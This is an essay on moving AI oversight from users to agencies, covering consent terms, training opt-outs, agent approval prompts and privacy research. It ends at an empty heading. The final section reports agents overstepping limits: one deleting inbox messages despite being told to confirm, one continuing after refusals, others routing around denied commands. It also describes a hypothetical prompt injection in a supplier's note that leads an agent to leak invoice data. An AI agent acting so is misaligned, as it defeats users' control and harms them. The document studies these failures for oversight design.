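# Moving AI oversight from individual users to competent agencies

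## What user controls are, and what overseeing an AI system involves

User controls let an individual permit, refuse, correct or report what an AI system does. In assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, a user can accept the terms or leave, keep conversations out of training, allow or block an action, and rate an answer. Governments have also set up institutions to examine these systems, including the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the European Commission's AI Office, and older consumer and data protection agencies have powers over the companies. How to divide the work between users and institutions is a policy question, but the answer depends on how much a person can see and stop with the controls on the screen, compared with an agency that has staff and legal powers.

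### One booking and four controls

A person in the United States who pays for ChatGPT and asks it to book a flight has already given her consent, an agreement, usually a click, that permits a service or a use of data. Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), using ChatGPT counts as agreeing. (Users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK have separate terms.) She agrees to check the output for accuracy. She also agrees to settle disputes by individual arbitration and gives up class actions, though she can opt out of arbitration within 30 days of opening the account and can still go to a small claims court. Where the law allows it, OpenAI's liability is capped at the greater of $100 or what she paid over the previous twelve months. If OpenAI later changes the terms and she disagrees, her remedy is to stop using the service. Nothing in the agreement gives her a say in how OpenAI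 builds or tests the model.

Another user control is the training opt-out, a setting or request by which a user declines to have her conversations used for training, as they otherwise would be by default. According to OpenAI's help page *Data controls in ChatGPT*, personal accounts share data for training until the user turns off a setting called "Improve the model for everyone". Turning it off does not delete saved chats. Voice mode and the working context from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, each have their own switch. OpenAI may also train on sessions in Daybreak, a programme for more sensitive work, whatever the setting. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* specifies that the opt-out covers only new conversations.

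Defaults can also change. Until the autumn of 2025, Anthropic trained on the chats of Claude users only if they had switched training on. After that, it could train on chats unless the user switched training off, as Wheeler (2025) recorded in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* for Open Terms Archive, which tracks terms of service. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* describes the same change as training on chats "if you choose to allow us to", a difference in wording that matters most to people who never open their settings. The update also says that the company keeps the data for five years.

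Now the assistant starts on the flight. It is working as an AI agent, a system that takes actions such as using websites rather than only producing text. Before certain actions, an agent shows an approval prompt, a request for the user to allow or refuse that action. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the default is a prompt before each new website. The user can instead let the software vet addresses or allow every site, though OpenAI advises against allowing every site. Paying for the ticket needs a separate confirmation because it is a financial commitment and hard to reverse. For connected apps such as email, OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists up to four answers on the approval card: refuse, allow once, allow low-risk actions from now on, or always allow. The last two reduce the number of prompts she will get later.

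Other products set different limits. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes a manual mode, an automatic mode in which the software reviews its own actions for safety, and a mode with no approvals or automatic checks. Automatic is the default in the version of the side panel that Anthropic is now rolling out. Anthropic bars purchases in every mode, so the same traveller could not buy her ticket through Claude in Chrome even if she were willing to approve it. The developer decides which actions need the user's approval, which go ahead without it, and which are blocked. Anthropic has a practical reason to ask less often, because people who see many prompts stop reading them closely, as its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* acknowledges.

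She may also want to stop the agent halfway. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, reviewed the public documentation of 30 widely used agents as it stood at the end of 2025 and found a pause or stop control documented for 20 of them. Four agents that ran autonomously had no documented stop option. Users of two browser agents, Perplexity's Comet and Browser Use, could not easily step in until the task had finished. The researchers ran no tests of their own, so some agents may have undocumented controls, and some documented controls may work badly.

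When the booking is done, she can press thumbs up or thumbs down. This is the easiest control to use but also the weakest, because she can tell OpenAI that an answer was bad but cannot require a reply or a fix. Few people would expect that, once she gives feedback, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation even if she has opted out of training.

### The five steps of oversight

Being able to press a button is a small part of overseeing an AI system. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task. They measure its effectiveness by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe. They model oversight as a loop in which overseers monitor the system, assess the risk, decide what to do and intervene, and the effects of the intervention inform further monitoring.

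Baldwin and Black (2008), in *Really responsive regulation*, studied how British agencies enforce environmental and fisheries rules, and split the work into five linked tasks: detecting breaches, developing tools for responding, enforcing with those tools, assessing whether they worked and modifying them. Overseeing AI involves much the same tasks. Someone has to detect a problem, judge how serious it is, decide on a remedy, enforce it and check that it worked. A failure at any one step can make the others useless. For example, a well-chosen remedy doesn't help the user if nobody enforces it.

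Set against those five steps, the controls in the flight example cover the following ground.

| User control | Detect | Judge | Decide | Enforce | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | No | Only the written terms, in advance | Accept or leave | Leave, or bring an individual claim | No |
| Training opt-out | No | The practice, as the company describes it | Yes, for one's own new conversations | The company applies the setting | No |
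| Approval prompt | One proposed action | That action, as the prompt describes it | Allow or refuse | The software holds the action | Sometimes, from the visible result |
| Stop or takeover | Only while watching | Yes, for the current task | Yes, for the current task | The software halts, if the control works | Sometimes, from the visible result |
| Feedback button | A fault the user has noticed | A rating | No | No | No |

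The approval prompt works best, and for a single action with a visible result it can cover nearly the whole loop. If the agent has picked the wrong date, the traveller notices, refuses, and sees the corrected booking. The opt-out is weaker than it looks, because she can't inspect the training set to check whether it contains her conversations and has to trust the company for the last two steps.

None of the controls let her see beyond her own account. An agent that mishandles one booking in a thousand will look faultless to nearly everyone who uses it. Gaube and colleagues address this by separating three layers of oversight, which they illustrate with a hospital that uses AI to read head scans. In the real-time layer, a radiologist corrects an error in one patient's report. In the systemic layer, developers or safety officers watch for drift across many scans and have the model retrained.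 In the compliance layer, an officer enforces legal and contractual duties. Consumer controls belong almost entirely to the real-time layer.

The hospital comparison also makes the consumer seem better prepared for oversight than she is. Gaube and colleagues wrote about high-risk professional uses, and they expect an organisation to assign overseers and train them, whereas the traveller gets no training. They also warn of an illusion of control, which arises when an arrangement makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it. OpenAI's terms come close to this by requiring users to evaluate output for accuracy, since users often ask the assistant questions they cannot answer themselves. The warning applies less to the flight, because the traveller knows when she wants to travel.

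### The parties

Real cases usually involve more people than the one user and one company discussed so far, and those people differ in what they can see and what they stand to lose.

The developer builds the model or agent, and the user gives the system its instructions. Often a deploying company stands between them and provides the system to its own staff or customers. HubSpot, a business software firm, offers agents that run on OpenAI's models and that customers configure themselves. Staufer and colleagues call the result a joint product, in which the platform cannot foresee every use and the customer cannot inspect the underlying model. Deploying companies also take choices away from individual users. In employer-managed workspaces, OpenAI's approval card omits the "always allow" option, and administrators of Claude in Chrome can block sites even if the employee has allowed them. Whether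 these restrictions protect the employee better depends on whose interests the employer is serving.

The controls described so far were never meant for third-party harm, which is harm to people who neither use the system nor agreed to its use. Such a person might be the recipient of an email that an agent sent, or the owner of a website it visited. For 21 of the 30 agents, Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of disclosing by default that the agent is an AI, and six agents explicitly presented their traffic to websites as ordinary human browsing. Amazon, which objected that Comet did not identify itself as an agent, could threaten legal action, but a small shop in practice cannot.

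Outsiders may also turn up in training data. In its policy for people who are not registered users, Anthropic acknowledges that material gathered from the web will incidentally contain names, contact details and work histories. Depending on where they live, these people can ask for access, correction or deletion, themselves or through an authorised agent. Anthropic says the rights are limited and it may decline a request where it has a lawful reason. In many countries the person can then complain to a data protection authority, the public body that enforces privacy law. But these rights are useful only to people who suspect that the training data includes their information.

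Government, the remaining party, writes the rules and pays for most of the agencies. It is also a large buyer of AI systems, which gives it interests of its own.

### What makes an agency competent

An institution that takes over oversight from users must be able to carry out the steps that users cannot. According to Gaube and colleagues, monitoring requires the right information and people able to interpret it, and intervention requires authority and the means to act. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 70*, in the consolidated text of July 2026, obliges EU member states to give their national AI authorities adequate money, equipment and staff, including enough permanent personnel with an in-depth understanding of AI, cybersecurity and fundamental rights. The authorities must act independently and impartially. Every two years, each government must report to the Commission on the authorities'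 finances and staffing and assess whether these are adequate.

Put together, these yield five requirements for a competent agency, each of which an observer can measure at least roughly:

- Expertise: count the permanent technical staff, and see whether they can run their own tests on a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general models of the day.
- Access: list what the body can examine, such as unreleased models, internal logs and incident records, and note whether it does so by right or by the company's permission.
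- Legal powers: list the orders and penalties open to it, then count how often it has used them.
- Resources: compare its budget and headcount with the number of companies and models in its charge.
- Independence: establish who appoints and dismisses its leaders, who pays for it, and who can edit or hold back its findings.

A body can be strong on one of these and have almost nothing on another. Expert testers without legal powers can report that a model is dangerous but can't make its developer act. An authority that can impose large fines but lacks access may never learn of any violations. The list also covers capacity rather than results, so an agency could satisfy all five and still work on the wrong problems.

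### Who could take over, and what users would keep

Delegation means giving an institution the task of overseeing AI on behalf of people who cannot do it well themselves. The institution need not be new, or even public. Candidates include consumer agencies, data protection authorities, AI safety institutes, the AI Office, and independent assessors, which are non-government organisations that examine a developer's models or safety practices. Brookings' *Artificial intelligence is another reason for a new digital agency*, a Biden-era commentary, argued for a single specialised federal body in the United States. This body would identify risks, develop codes of conduct with industry experts, and penalise companies that broke them. Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, held that existing statutes already applied to AI. The commentary accepted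 this but argued that the statutes dated from an industrial economy (her own agency's from 1914), and that the work of separate sector agencies would not amount to an overall policy. Having industry help write the codes also risks regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it regulates more than the public.

Some oversight has already moved away from users without a legislature voting for it. When Claude in Chrome runs in automatic mode, software written by the developer, rather than the user, checks each action. This software may well be a better check than a tired person clicking "allow", but it is less independent than a competent agency would be, because the company that designs it also makes the product being checked.

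Users can also keep their controls when oversight is delegated. Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, reviewed 22 agent systems and identified six interface features that regulators could require, including visible plans, a way to interrupt the agent and take over, and a memory that the user can inspect and edit. Several jurisdictions already set a similar requirement for marketing emails, which must have a one-click unsubscribe button. Feng and colleagues want evaluators such as AISI and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, to verify that the features work. The user would still decide when to stop the agent, and an evaluator would have checked that the stop button works. The proposal does not ensure that users pay attention. Feng and colleagues concede this about "watch mode", which requires the user to supervise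 the agent on sensitive sites but cannot prevent them from looking at the screen without taking anything in.

There are good reasons to leave decisions with users. The traveller knows her dates, her budget and how much she minds a stranger's software reading her email better than any agency ever will. Many of the choices are also hers by right, including those an expert would call mistakes. An institution, however, can compare thousands of cases, demand records that a company would rather keep private, and order a change that reaches everyone, including outsiders. Which advantages matter more depends on the problem, and evidence that either users or institutions do poorly does not show that the other would do well.

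British fisheries enforcement shows how an agency can struggle with the first step, detecting breaches. Baldwin and Black report that inspectors had funds to examine only a very small share of vessels and landings, and that official auditors called the number of undetected breaches "impossible to determine". The quota system therefore relied on fishing crews to report their own catches, and they under-reported extensively. An agency overseeing AI would be in much the same position if it heard of incidents only from developers.

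## Consent notices and opt-outs: what privacy research found

People were accepting website terms unread long before they could use AI agents, and privacy researchers have spent about twenty years measuring how well this kind of consent works. A click is real agreement only if the person read the notice, understood it and could have refused, and it protects them only if the company then does what they chose. Most of the research covers ordinary websites and cookies, but AI services use much the same notices and settings.

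### Reading the notice

In the late 1990s the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) hoped people would compare privacy policies and favour the sites with better ones. In *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies*, McDonald and Cranor (2008) worked out how long it would take an American to read, once a year, the policy of every site she visited.

- **Time per policy:** A typical policy on the 75 most popular websites ran to 2,514 words. At 250 words a minute, that takes about 10 minutes.
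- **Sites per year:** Data from Nielsen, an audience measurement company, suggested about 59 different sites a month at work and 112 at home. Multiplying by 12 would count many sites repeatedly, so McDonald and Cranor scaled the totals down: 59 × 12 × 0.66 ≈ 467 at work, and 112 × 12 × 0.74 ≈ 995 at home. Together that makes 1,462 sites.
- **Total:** 1,462 policies at 10 minutes each come to about 244 hours a year, or 40 minutes a day.

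The paper's low and high estimates are 181 and 304 hours. Later writers often quote 201 hours, which appears in the conclusion but does not match the paper's own calculation.

The least certain input is the annual number of sites, 1,462. Nielsen had no annual count, so McDonald and Cranor scaled up from the overlap between one week's browsing and the next. Over a whole year people probably return to the same sites more than that, which would make the estimate too high. But a 25-person study they used as a check pointed towards more sites. They also tested skimming in an online study with 212 participants, who typically took 6.3 minutes to find one basic fact, the company's street address. At that rate, skimming would still take 154 hours a year, and even a third of that would be more time than most people spend on their taxes.

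Privacy policies have since become longer. According to Solove's *Murky Consent* (2024), those of the twenty most-used apps averaged 3,964 words in 2018, 58% more than McDonald and Cranor's figure.

*Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2014) tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 online software companies. Only one or two in every 1,000 retail software shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read only a small part of it. The study tested an argument against regulating standard contracts, that a few careful buyers can keep the terms fair for everyone because sellers don't want to lose them. One or two in a thousand is probably too few to worry a seller. Since opening the agreement took little effort, Bakos and colleagues concluded that the obstacle was reading and understanding it.

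Sophos News (2016) reported that Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch recruited 543 undergraduates for a study of sign-ups to NameDrop, a fictitious social network. According to That's Nonsense's *Social media users tricked into giving up firstborn child*, the researchers adapted its terms from LinkedIn's and added a clause requiring users to hand over their firstborn child. The terms also allowed NameDrop to share data with employers and the National Security Agency. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch reported in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* that 98% of the students missed these clauses. About three-quarters used a quick sign-up option to skip the privacy policy. The others spent an average of 73 seconds on it, though reading it would take about half an hour.

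Students trying out a free website for researchers may well be less careful than people opening a bank account. But hardly any of the software shoppers read the terms either, even though they had their own money at stake.

### Understanding it

One possible remedy is to write shorter, clearer notices. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, has required "clear and plain language" since 2018, but one before-and-after comparison that Solove cites found "scant" improvement in readability.

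Simpler wording may not help much. In an experiment by Omri Ben-Shahar and Adam Chilton, simplifying a privacy notice had essentially no effect on how well people understood it, how much they were willing to disclose or what privacy rights they expected to have. In 2009, McDonald, Cranor and two co-authors compared several formats, including a short standardised one, and found that readers could not reliably understand a company's practices from any of them.

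Part of the problem is that many people misunderstand what a privacy policy is. In a 2014 Pew survey, 52% of respondents believed that a company with a privacy policy keeps all the information it collects confidential. But a privacy policy may simply disclose that the company sells the data.

A short notice also leaves out most of what the company does, while a full one is too long and technical for most readers. Neither is likely to include what a person most needs to know, which is the risk that the company's use of her data will harm her. Solove, who has studied privacy for more than 25 years, admits he cannot tell whether he should use a smart doorbell or share details of his life on Facebook. To judge a single company properly, he would have to question its engineers, read its contracts with other firms and examine its security, and he has no time to do this for thousands.

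### Being free to refuse

Cookie banners are a good way to test how freely people choose. Cookies are small files that let a website, or an advertiser working with it, recognise someone's browser. EU law requires sites to get a visitor's agreement before using cookies for tracking, and researchers can change a banner's design and count how many visitors agree.

*(Un)informed Consent* (Utz, Degeling and colleagues, 2019) reports three field experiments with more than 80,000 visitors to a German website. The experiments varied the consent banner's position, choices and wording. Visitors were more likely to respond to a banner in the lower left of the screen. More of them accepted tracking when they had a simple yes-or-no choice than when they had to approve each category or company. Highlighting the "accept" button or ticking boxes in advance had a large effect on visitors' choices. When the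 boxes started out empty, as EU law requires, only about one visitor in a thousand agreed to tracking by third parties.

Many visitors ignored the banner, which counts as refusing under an opt-in rule but would have counted as agreeing under an opt-out rule. That last figure therefore doesn't show that 99.9% of people object to tracking.

For *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020) collected the consent banner designs from 680 of the most popular websites in the UK and found that only 11.8% met minimal legal requirements. In an experiment with 40 participants, they also found that removing the "reject all" button from the first page raised the rate of consent by 22 to 23 percentage points, while showing more detailed options there lowered it by 8 to 20 points. Forty people is a small sample, so I would not put much weight on the exact sizes, but the much larger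 German experiment also found that a banner's design affects whether people consent.

People sometimes have little room to refuse, whatever the banner looks like. Under the GDPR, regulators presume that consent is not free if a company withholds a service from people who refuse data uses the service does not need. California is more lenient and lets a business charge people more for refusing to let it transfer their data, if the difference reasonably reflects the data's value to the business. Adding options also has drawbacks. In one experiment that Solove describes, people who had more privacy options felt more regret and were less satisfied with their choices.

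### Whether the company obeys

People who read a consent notice, understand it and refuse usually can't see whether the company respects their refusal. But researchers can check by refusing on thousands of sites and recording what the sites do next.

*Do Cookie Banners Respect my Choice?* (Matte, Bielova and Santos, 2020) examined 1,426 European websites whose banners used a common advertising industry standard. Of these, 141 registered consent before the visitor had chosen anything, and 27 registered consent after an explicit refusal. *Automated Large-Scale Analysis of Cookie Notice Compliance* (Bouhoula, Kubicek and colleagues, 2024) covered 97,000 websites popular in the EU and found that 65.4% of those offering a way to reject cookies probably collected user data after a refusal.

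The gap between the two results is smaller than it looks, because Matte and colleagues checked what the banner had recorded, while Bouhoula and colleagues checked which cookies the site then set. A site can record a refusal correctly and still track the visitor. Bouhoula and colleagues, whose study was larger, used software to classify what each cookie was for, so some of the apparent violations may be classification mistakes. Even allowing generously for such mistakes, people who click "reject" cannot rely on sites to honor their refusal.

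### Solove's case against privacy self-management

Daniel Solove, a law professor at George Washington University, developed the best-known theory of why this approach fails. His *Privacy Self-Management* (2013) described a model in which the law gives people rights over their data and leaves them to weigh the drawbacks and benefits. Their consent then legitimises nearly any use. He considered the model necessary but thought lawmakers expected too much of it.

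His argument applies even to people who read carefully. Thousands of organisations may hold data about one person, and while she might manage her privacy sensibly with five of them, she cannot do so with all of them.

Users cannot foresee how their data will be used later, because companies can combine pieces that looked harmless when users gave them away. *The AI Inference Problem in Privacy Law* (Solove, 2026) describes how Target, the American retailer, used purchases such as unscented lotion and vitamins to work out which customers were pregnant. The customers knew that Target had a record of their shopping, but not that they were disclosing a pregnancy. AI makes such inferences easier to draw and harder to predict, and Solove cites a review of 327 studies that inferred traits including health, religion and sexual orientation from other data.

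Some of his examples sound more impressive than they are. He reports that researchers used Facebook likes to identify people's political party 85% of the time and their race 95% of the time. These figures come from a 2013 study by Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel and measure how often a model, given one person from each of two groups, could tell which was which. Guessing would get 50%, and labelling one person at a time is harder. But his argument depends only on companies being able to infer things people did not mean to reveal, and the evidence for that is strong.

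Finally, harm can accumulate. A shopper who accepts tracking for a 10% discount gets the discount now, while the harm is uncertain and depends on what else companies learn about her over the years. Each decision may look reasonable even if she would have rejected the combined result.

A common reply is that people who don't read notices don't care much about privacy. Solove answers that people often avoid thinking about things that matter to them, particularly when they doubt they can decide well. Both explanations fit the reading studies. Telling them apart requires seeing what people do when the choice is easy and has a clear effect. Apple's tracking prompt, discussed below, comes close to such a test.

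If consent works so badly, the law could ignore it and decide for everyone. Solove rejects this. Some people are happy to trade data for discounts or to share their location for a service they like, and a government that overruled every flawed choice would have to manage almost every use of data. His proposed compromise is "murky consent", under which a click gives the company only a weak and limited permission that regulators can later declare invalid. The company would also have four duties:

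- to obtain consent appropriately
- to avoid thwarting people's reasonable expectations
- to be loyal to the people whose data it holds
- to avoid creating unreasonable risks

Applied to AI, the second duty might stop OpenAI from training on conversations that opted-out users have rated. Murky consent reduces the work for users but creates a great deal for regulators and courts, which have to decide what the vague terms "reasonable" and "loyal" mean in each case.

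In *How to Maintain Our Privacy in the AI Age* (2026), written for a general audience, Solove puts more weight than before on what companies do and less on what users agree to. According to the summary in Schneier on Security's *Protecting Privacy in an AI Era* (2026), he wants the law to hold technology companies accountable as it does food and drug companies. They would have to collect as little data as possible and act in their users' interests. They would be liable for negligent or reckless design and for algorithms that cause harm, and people from several affected groups would review new technologies.

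Solove (2026), in *Tiger King vs. AI Tiger King*, extends the argument from privacy to dangerous AI, comparing AI companies with the private tiger parks in a Netflix series. He quotes Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing, which warns that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Solove finds it outrageous that the law lets a company go ahead despite this risk and rely on its own guardrails. Liability is also a weak remedy for harms on that scale, because a company cannot pay for damage that exceeds everything it owns, so someone would have to act before the harm occurs.

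Liability also requires someone to bring a case. Solove (2026) argues in *Enforcing Privacy Law* that government penalties are too small and too rare to deter companies, which makes private lawsuits essential. Yet OpenAI's American users give up the right to take part in class actions when they accept its terms, and few people would sue alone over a small loss. Hartzog and Solove (2026) argue in *Privacy as Contract?* that treating privacy notices as contracts would not solve this, because contract law relies on the same idea of individual control and mostly helps companies impose their terms.

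### One choice that applies everywhere

The more successful user controls let a person decide once and apply her decision to many companies. An early example is the US National Do Not Call Registry, which holds more than 250 million phone numbers. Without it, people would have to tell each telemarketer separately to stop calling. Scammers ignore the registry, but law-abiding companies have to check it.

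Similar ideas failed on the web when companies were free to ignore them. Solove writes that Do Not Track, a browser setting that asked sites not to track the user, "fizzled into irrelevance" because neither the US nor the EU enforced it. He doubts that software can make privacy choices well in general, since a sensible choice depends on the situation. But he thinks it can easily serve people who want to refuse everything, and universal opt-outs are designed for them.

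Since April 2021, Apple has required iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking users across other companies' apps and websites. Allowing and refusing are equally easy, and users can turn off all such requests with one setting. If a user refuses, the phone withholds the identifier that advertisers had relied on. Flurry, an app analytics company, found that only about 4% of daily users in the US allowed tracking in the first weeks. Later industry counts that included only people who had seen a prompt were much higher, so 4% is a poor guide to what people choose when asked. The refusals still mattered to advertisers. In February 2022, Meta's finance chief, David Wehner, estimated that Apple's changes would cost the company about $10 billion that year.

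This is fairly good evidence that people do care about privacy. Many people who never open a privacy policy said no to tracking when they had a short question and a button that worked. But the protection was incomplete. *Goodbye Tracking?* (Kollnig, Shuba and colleagues, 2022) compared 1,759 iPhone apps before and after the change and confirmed that tracking individuals had become harder, but many apps still collected device details that could identify people in other ways. Apple also has its own advertising business, so it is not a neutral guardian, and in March 2025 France's competition authority fined it €150 million over how it had introduced the prompt.

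**Global Privacy Control** is a signal that browsers automatically send to websites, asking them not to sell or share the user's data. It works much like Do Not Track, except that California and several other states require businesses to obey it. Browsers such as Firefox and Brave already offer it, and from January 2027 California will require every browser to include such a setting. Legal backing has helped, but when Consumer Reports tested 40 online retailers in 2025, 12 appeared to ignore opt-out requests. A browser can only send the signal and rely on the website to act on it, whereas Apple can enforce a refusal through the phone itself.

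Data brokers buy and sell information about people who have usually never heard of them, which makes opting out of each one separately especially impractical. In 2020 Consumer Reports asked more than 500 Californians to try opting out at 214 brokers. For 42.5% of the brokers, at least one of three testers could not find the required link. California's privacy agency urged residents to use their rights with an advertisement that read "The ball is in your court". In a post republished by PogoWasRight, Solove objected that this puts the burden on people who are ill-equipped for it and leads others to blame them when they fail.

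The same agency now runs a much better tool, the state's Delete Request and Opt-out Platform. Since January 2026, a Californian has been able to use it to send a single request to more than 500 registered brokers. The brokers had to start processing requests in August 2026. They must check for new requests at least every 45 days and keep deleting any new data they acquire about the person. Fines run to $200 a day for each request a broker fails to carry out, and independent audits begin in 2028. It is too early to know how many brokers comply. The platform doesn't cover some public records or any data a company collected directly from its own customers.

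In all three cases, the user makes a simple decision and someone more powerful carries it out. This suggests that the failures described earlier come less from giving people a choice than from making them repeat it thousands of times, with nobody checking the result. Universal opt-outs still need an institution to enforce them, and they suit blanket refusals better than finer preferences. A universal "no" does little for someone who is willing to share health data with a hospital but not with an insurer.

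### Opting out of AI training

AI companies offer nothing like this for training data. Each has its own setting or form, with its own default, and the two best-known changes of 2025 both required people to act if they wanted to refuse.

When Anthropic began training on consumer chats unless users declined, existing Claude users saw a pop-up with a large "Accept" button. A training switch below it, in smaller type, was already set to "on". Users could turn it off there or later in their settings. The choice applies to new chats and to old ones that the user reopens. If a user declines, Anthropic keeps their chats for 30 days instead of five years. Showing users the choice was better than quietly changing the policy, but the cookie experiments suggest that a prominent button and a switch already set to "on" will lead many more people to agree than a neutral question would.

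Meta told its European users in April 2025 that it would train AI on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts and on their conversations with its assistant. It excluded private messages between friends and family. Training began in late May, after a court in Cologne declined to block it. Meta relied on "legitimate interests" rather than consent as its legal basis under the GDPR, which lets a company use people's data without their agreement but gives them a right to object. The notification linked to an objection form, and Meta promised to honour every objection. Americans had no equivalent right to object.

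Few figures exist on how many people use these opt-outs. The closest evidence on Meta is a 2025 survey of 1,000 of its users in Germany, commissioned by the privacy group noyb. Only 7% said they wanted Meta to use their data for AI. The result deserves some caution because noyb campaigns against the training, and saying no to a pollster takes less effort than finding an opt-out form. Still, if the true figure is near 7%, including users by default does not match what most of them want.

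Even a perfect opt-out would miss much of the data. A person can object to Meta's use of her own posts, but a friend may publish a photo of her or mention her in a caption. Meta acknowledges that it may process such information even about people who have no account. Much other training data comes from scraping, the automated copying of web pages. Pistilli and Trevelin (2025) point out in *Can AI be Consentful?* that scraping gives people no notice and no chance to refuse. They cite Clearview AI, which collected billions of photos from social media and other sites to build a facial recognition tool that police forces later used. A website owner can ask scrapers to stay away through a small file called robots.txt, but the file is not legally binding, and the people described on the site don't get to decide whether it is used.

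The universal tools don't fill this gap either. Global Privacy Control covers selling and sharing data, so it does not stop a company from training on its own users' chats. California's deletion platform applies to data brokers, so it probably wouldn't cover a developer that scrapes the web for its own models without selling the data.

Opting out can also come too late. Once a company has trained a model on someone's data, the data has influenced the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, and there is no simple way to remove that influence. Pistilli and Trevelin conclude that people cannot meaningfully withdraw consent unless the company retrains the model completely, and they suspect that even this might leave traces. They are probably too pessimistic about the future, because developers train new models often and can leave a person's data out of the next one. But the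 old model may stay in use for years, and if the developer has published it for download, as Meta has done with many of its models, nobody can recall the copies.

Opting out also does little to stop companies from inferring personal facts. A model can learn from millions of other people that certain purchases suggest a pregnancy or that certain phrases suggest depression, and a company can apply those patterns to someone who has refused every request for her data. Her refusal removes only one example from the training set, so the model can still learn the patterns.

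## Asking users to approve what an AI agent does

Approval prompts avoid some of the problems with consent notices and opt-outs, at least for a single clear decision such as buying a plane ticket. Coding agents are a harder case because they run on a developer's computer, can reach most of her files, and may take hundreds of actions in one session. Most research on approval prompts concerns these agents, especially OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. In an experiment with more than a thousand people, fewer than one in seven refused a clearly dangerous command.

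### What the user sees

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent asks for approval. The language model proposes an action, often a command for the shell, the text interface developers use to run programs. The surrounding software checks the command against its rules, then runs it immediately, blocks it, or shows it to the user and waits for her decision. If she allows it, the software runs the command, and the model receives the result and proposes its next action. If she refuses, the model may look for another way to finish the task.

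The command a user is asked to approve can be hard to read. In one example, a user asked Codex to replace the word "hello" in a file. The approval prompt showed a dense string of shell code that checked whether the file existed, stopped with an error if it didn't, made the replacement and then searched the file for both the old word and the new one. A programmer could work out that this was harmless, but that might take longer than making the edit by hand. One option in the prompt was to allow the command and not be asked again about `sed -i`, which can edit almost any file in place. Short commands can be just as opaque. `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains.

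Even an accurate and readable approval prompt may leave out what makes an action dangerous. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, and it later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary. To spot the problem, the user would have to know what the agent put in the file several steps earlier.

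In one study, 80 volunteers judged 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, as a test of whether better prompts would help. People who saw a conventional prompt approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. The rate was 43.3% when the prompt gave the exact details of the action, and 32.5% when it also included the user's original instructions and a log of the agent's earlier steps. It fell to 24.2% when the prompt explained the combined effect of those steps. With only 20 people per version, the drop from 32.5% to 24.2% could easily be due to chance, but the overall drop is large.

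The better prompts took longer to answer. The median decision took 33 seconds with the best version and 16 with the conventional one. At 33 seconds each, a hundred prompts would take about 55 minutes. Half the requests the volunteers judged were unsafe, which probably kept them more alert than a developer who rarely sees a dangerous one.

Refusing one command does not prevent an agent from running a different command with the same effect. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners. One had refused several of Codex's requests while debugging. The agent stopped asking but kept working, and the practitioner could not tell whether it was still respecting those refusals.

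Simply telling an agent to ask first is weaker still. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her inbox anyway. In *A Life of Its Own*, Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026) inspected twelve open-source projects for building personal agents and concluded that whether a limit holds depends on whether code enforces it or the model is only told to obey it.

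### Volume and habit

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), approval prompts require developers to make dozens or hundreds of important security decisions a day. The resulting inattention, also common with cookie banners, is called approval fatigue.

One practitioner whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed said that reading each request defeats the purpose of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". Of the 107 people who answered questions about permissions in a follow-up survey, about 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. But 77% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, which are riskier. These figures are self-reported, and people probably overestimate how carefully they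 read.

There is some evidence that people reviewing AI agents' work approve it out of habit. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to open-source projects. Between the first and second half of each person's reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and comments became fewer and shorter. Approval of human-written code fell over the same months, so the reviewers were not simply becoming more lenient. The agents may have been writing better code, which would justify some of the extra approvals, but the study did not measure its quality directly. Reviewing code also differs from answering a permission prompt, but it usually gets more time and thought, so a decline in care there is discouraging.

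Many users reduce prompts by giving the agent broad standing permissions. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one rule letting shell commands run without a prompt. Five percent had written a rule that allows any command, and 43% had written one that allows any program in a language such as Python, which gives the agent nearly the same freedom. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

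Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, including wiped drives, leaked passwords and security flaws that had not yet caused harm. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let actions through automatically, often with a setting known as "YOLO mode", and in 31 the prompt had not told the user enough (some reports involved both). The user was usually not the only weak point. The model's mistakes were a factor in 168 of the 290 reports, and failures in the surrounding software in 218. People are more likely to publish failures than uneventful sessions, so these figures can't be used to estimate how often agents cause damage.

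### The test with planted commands

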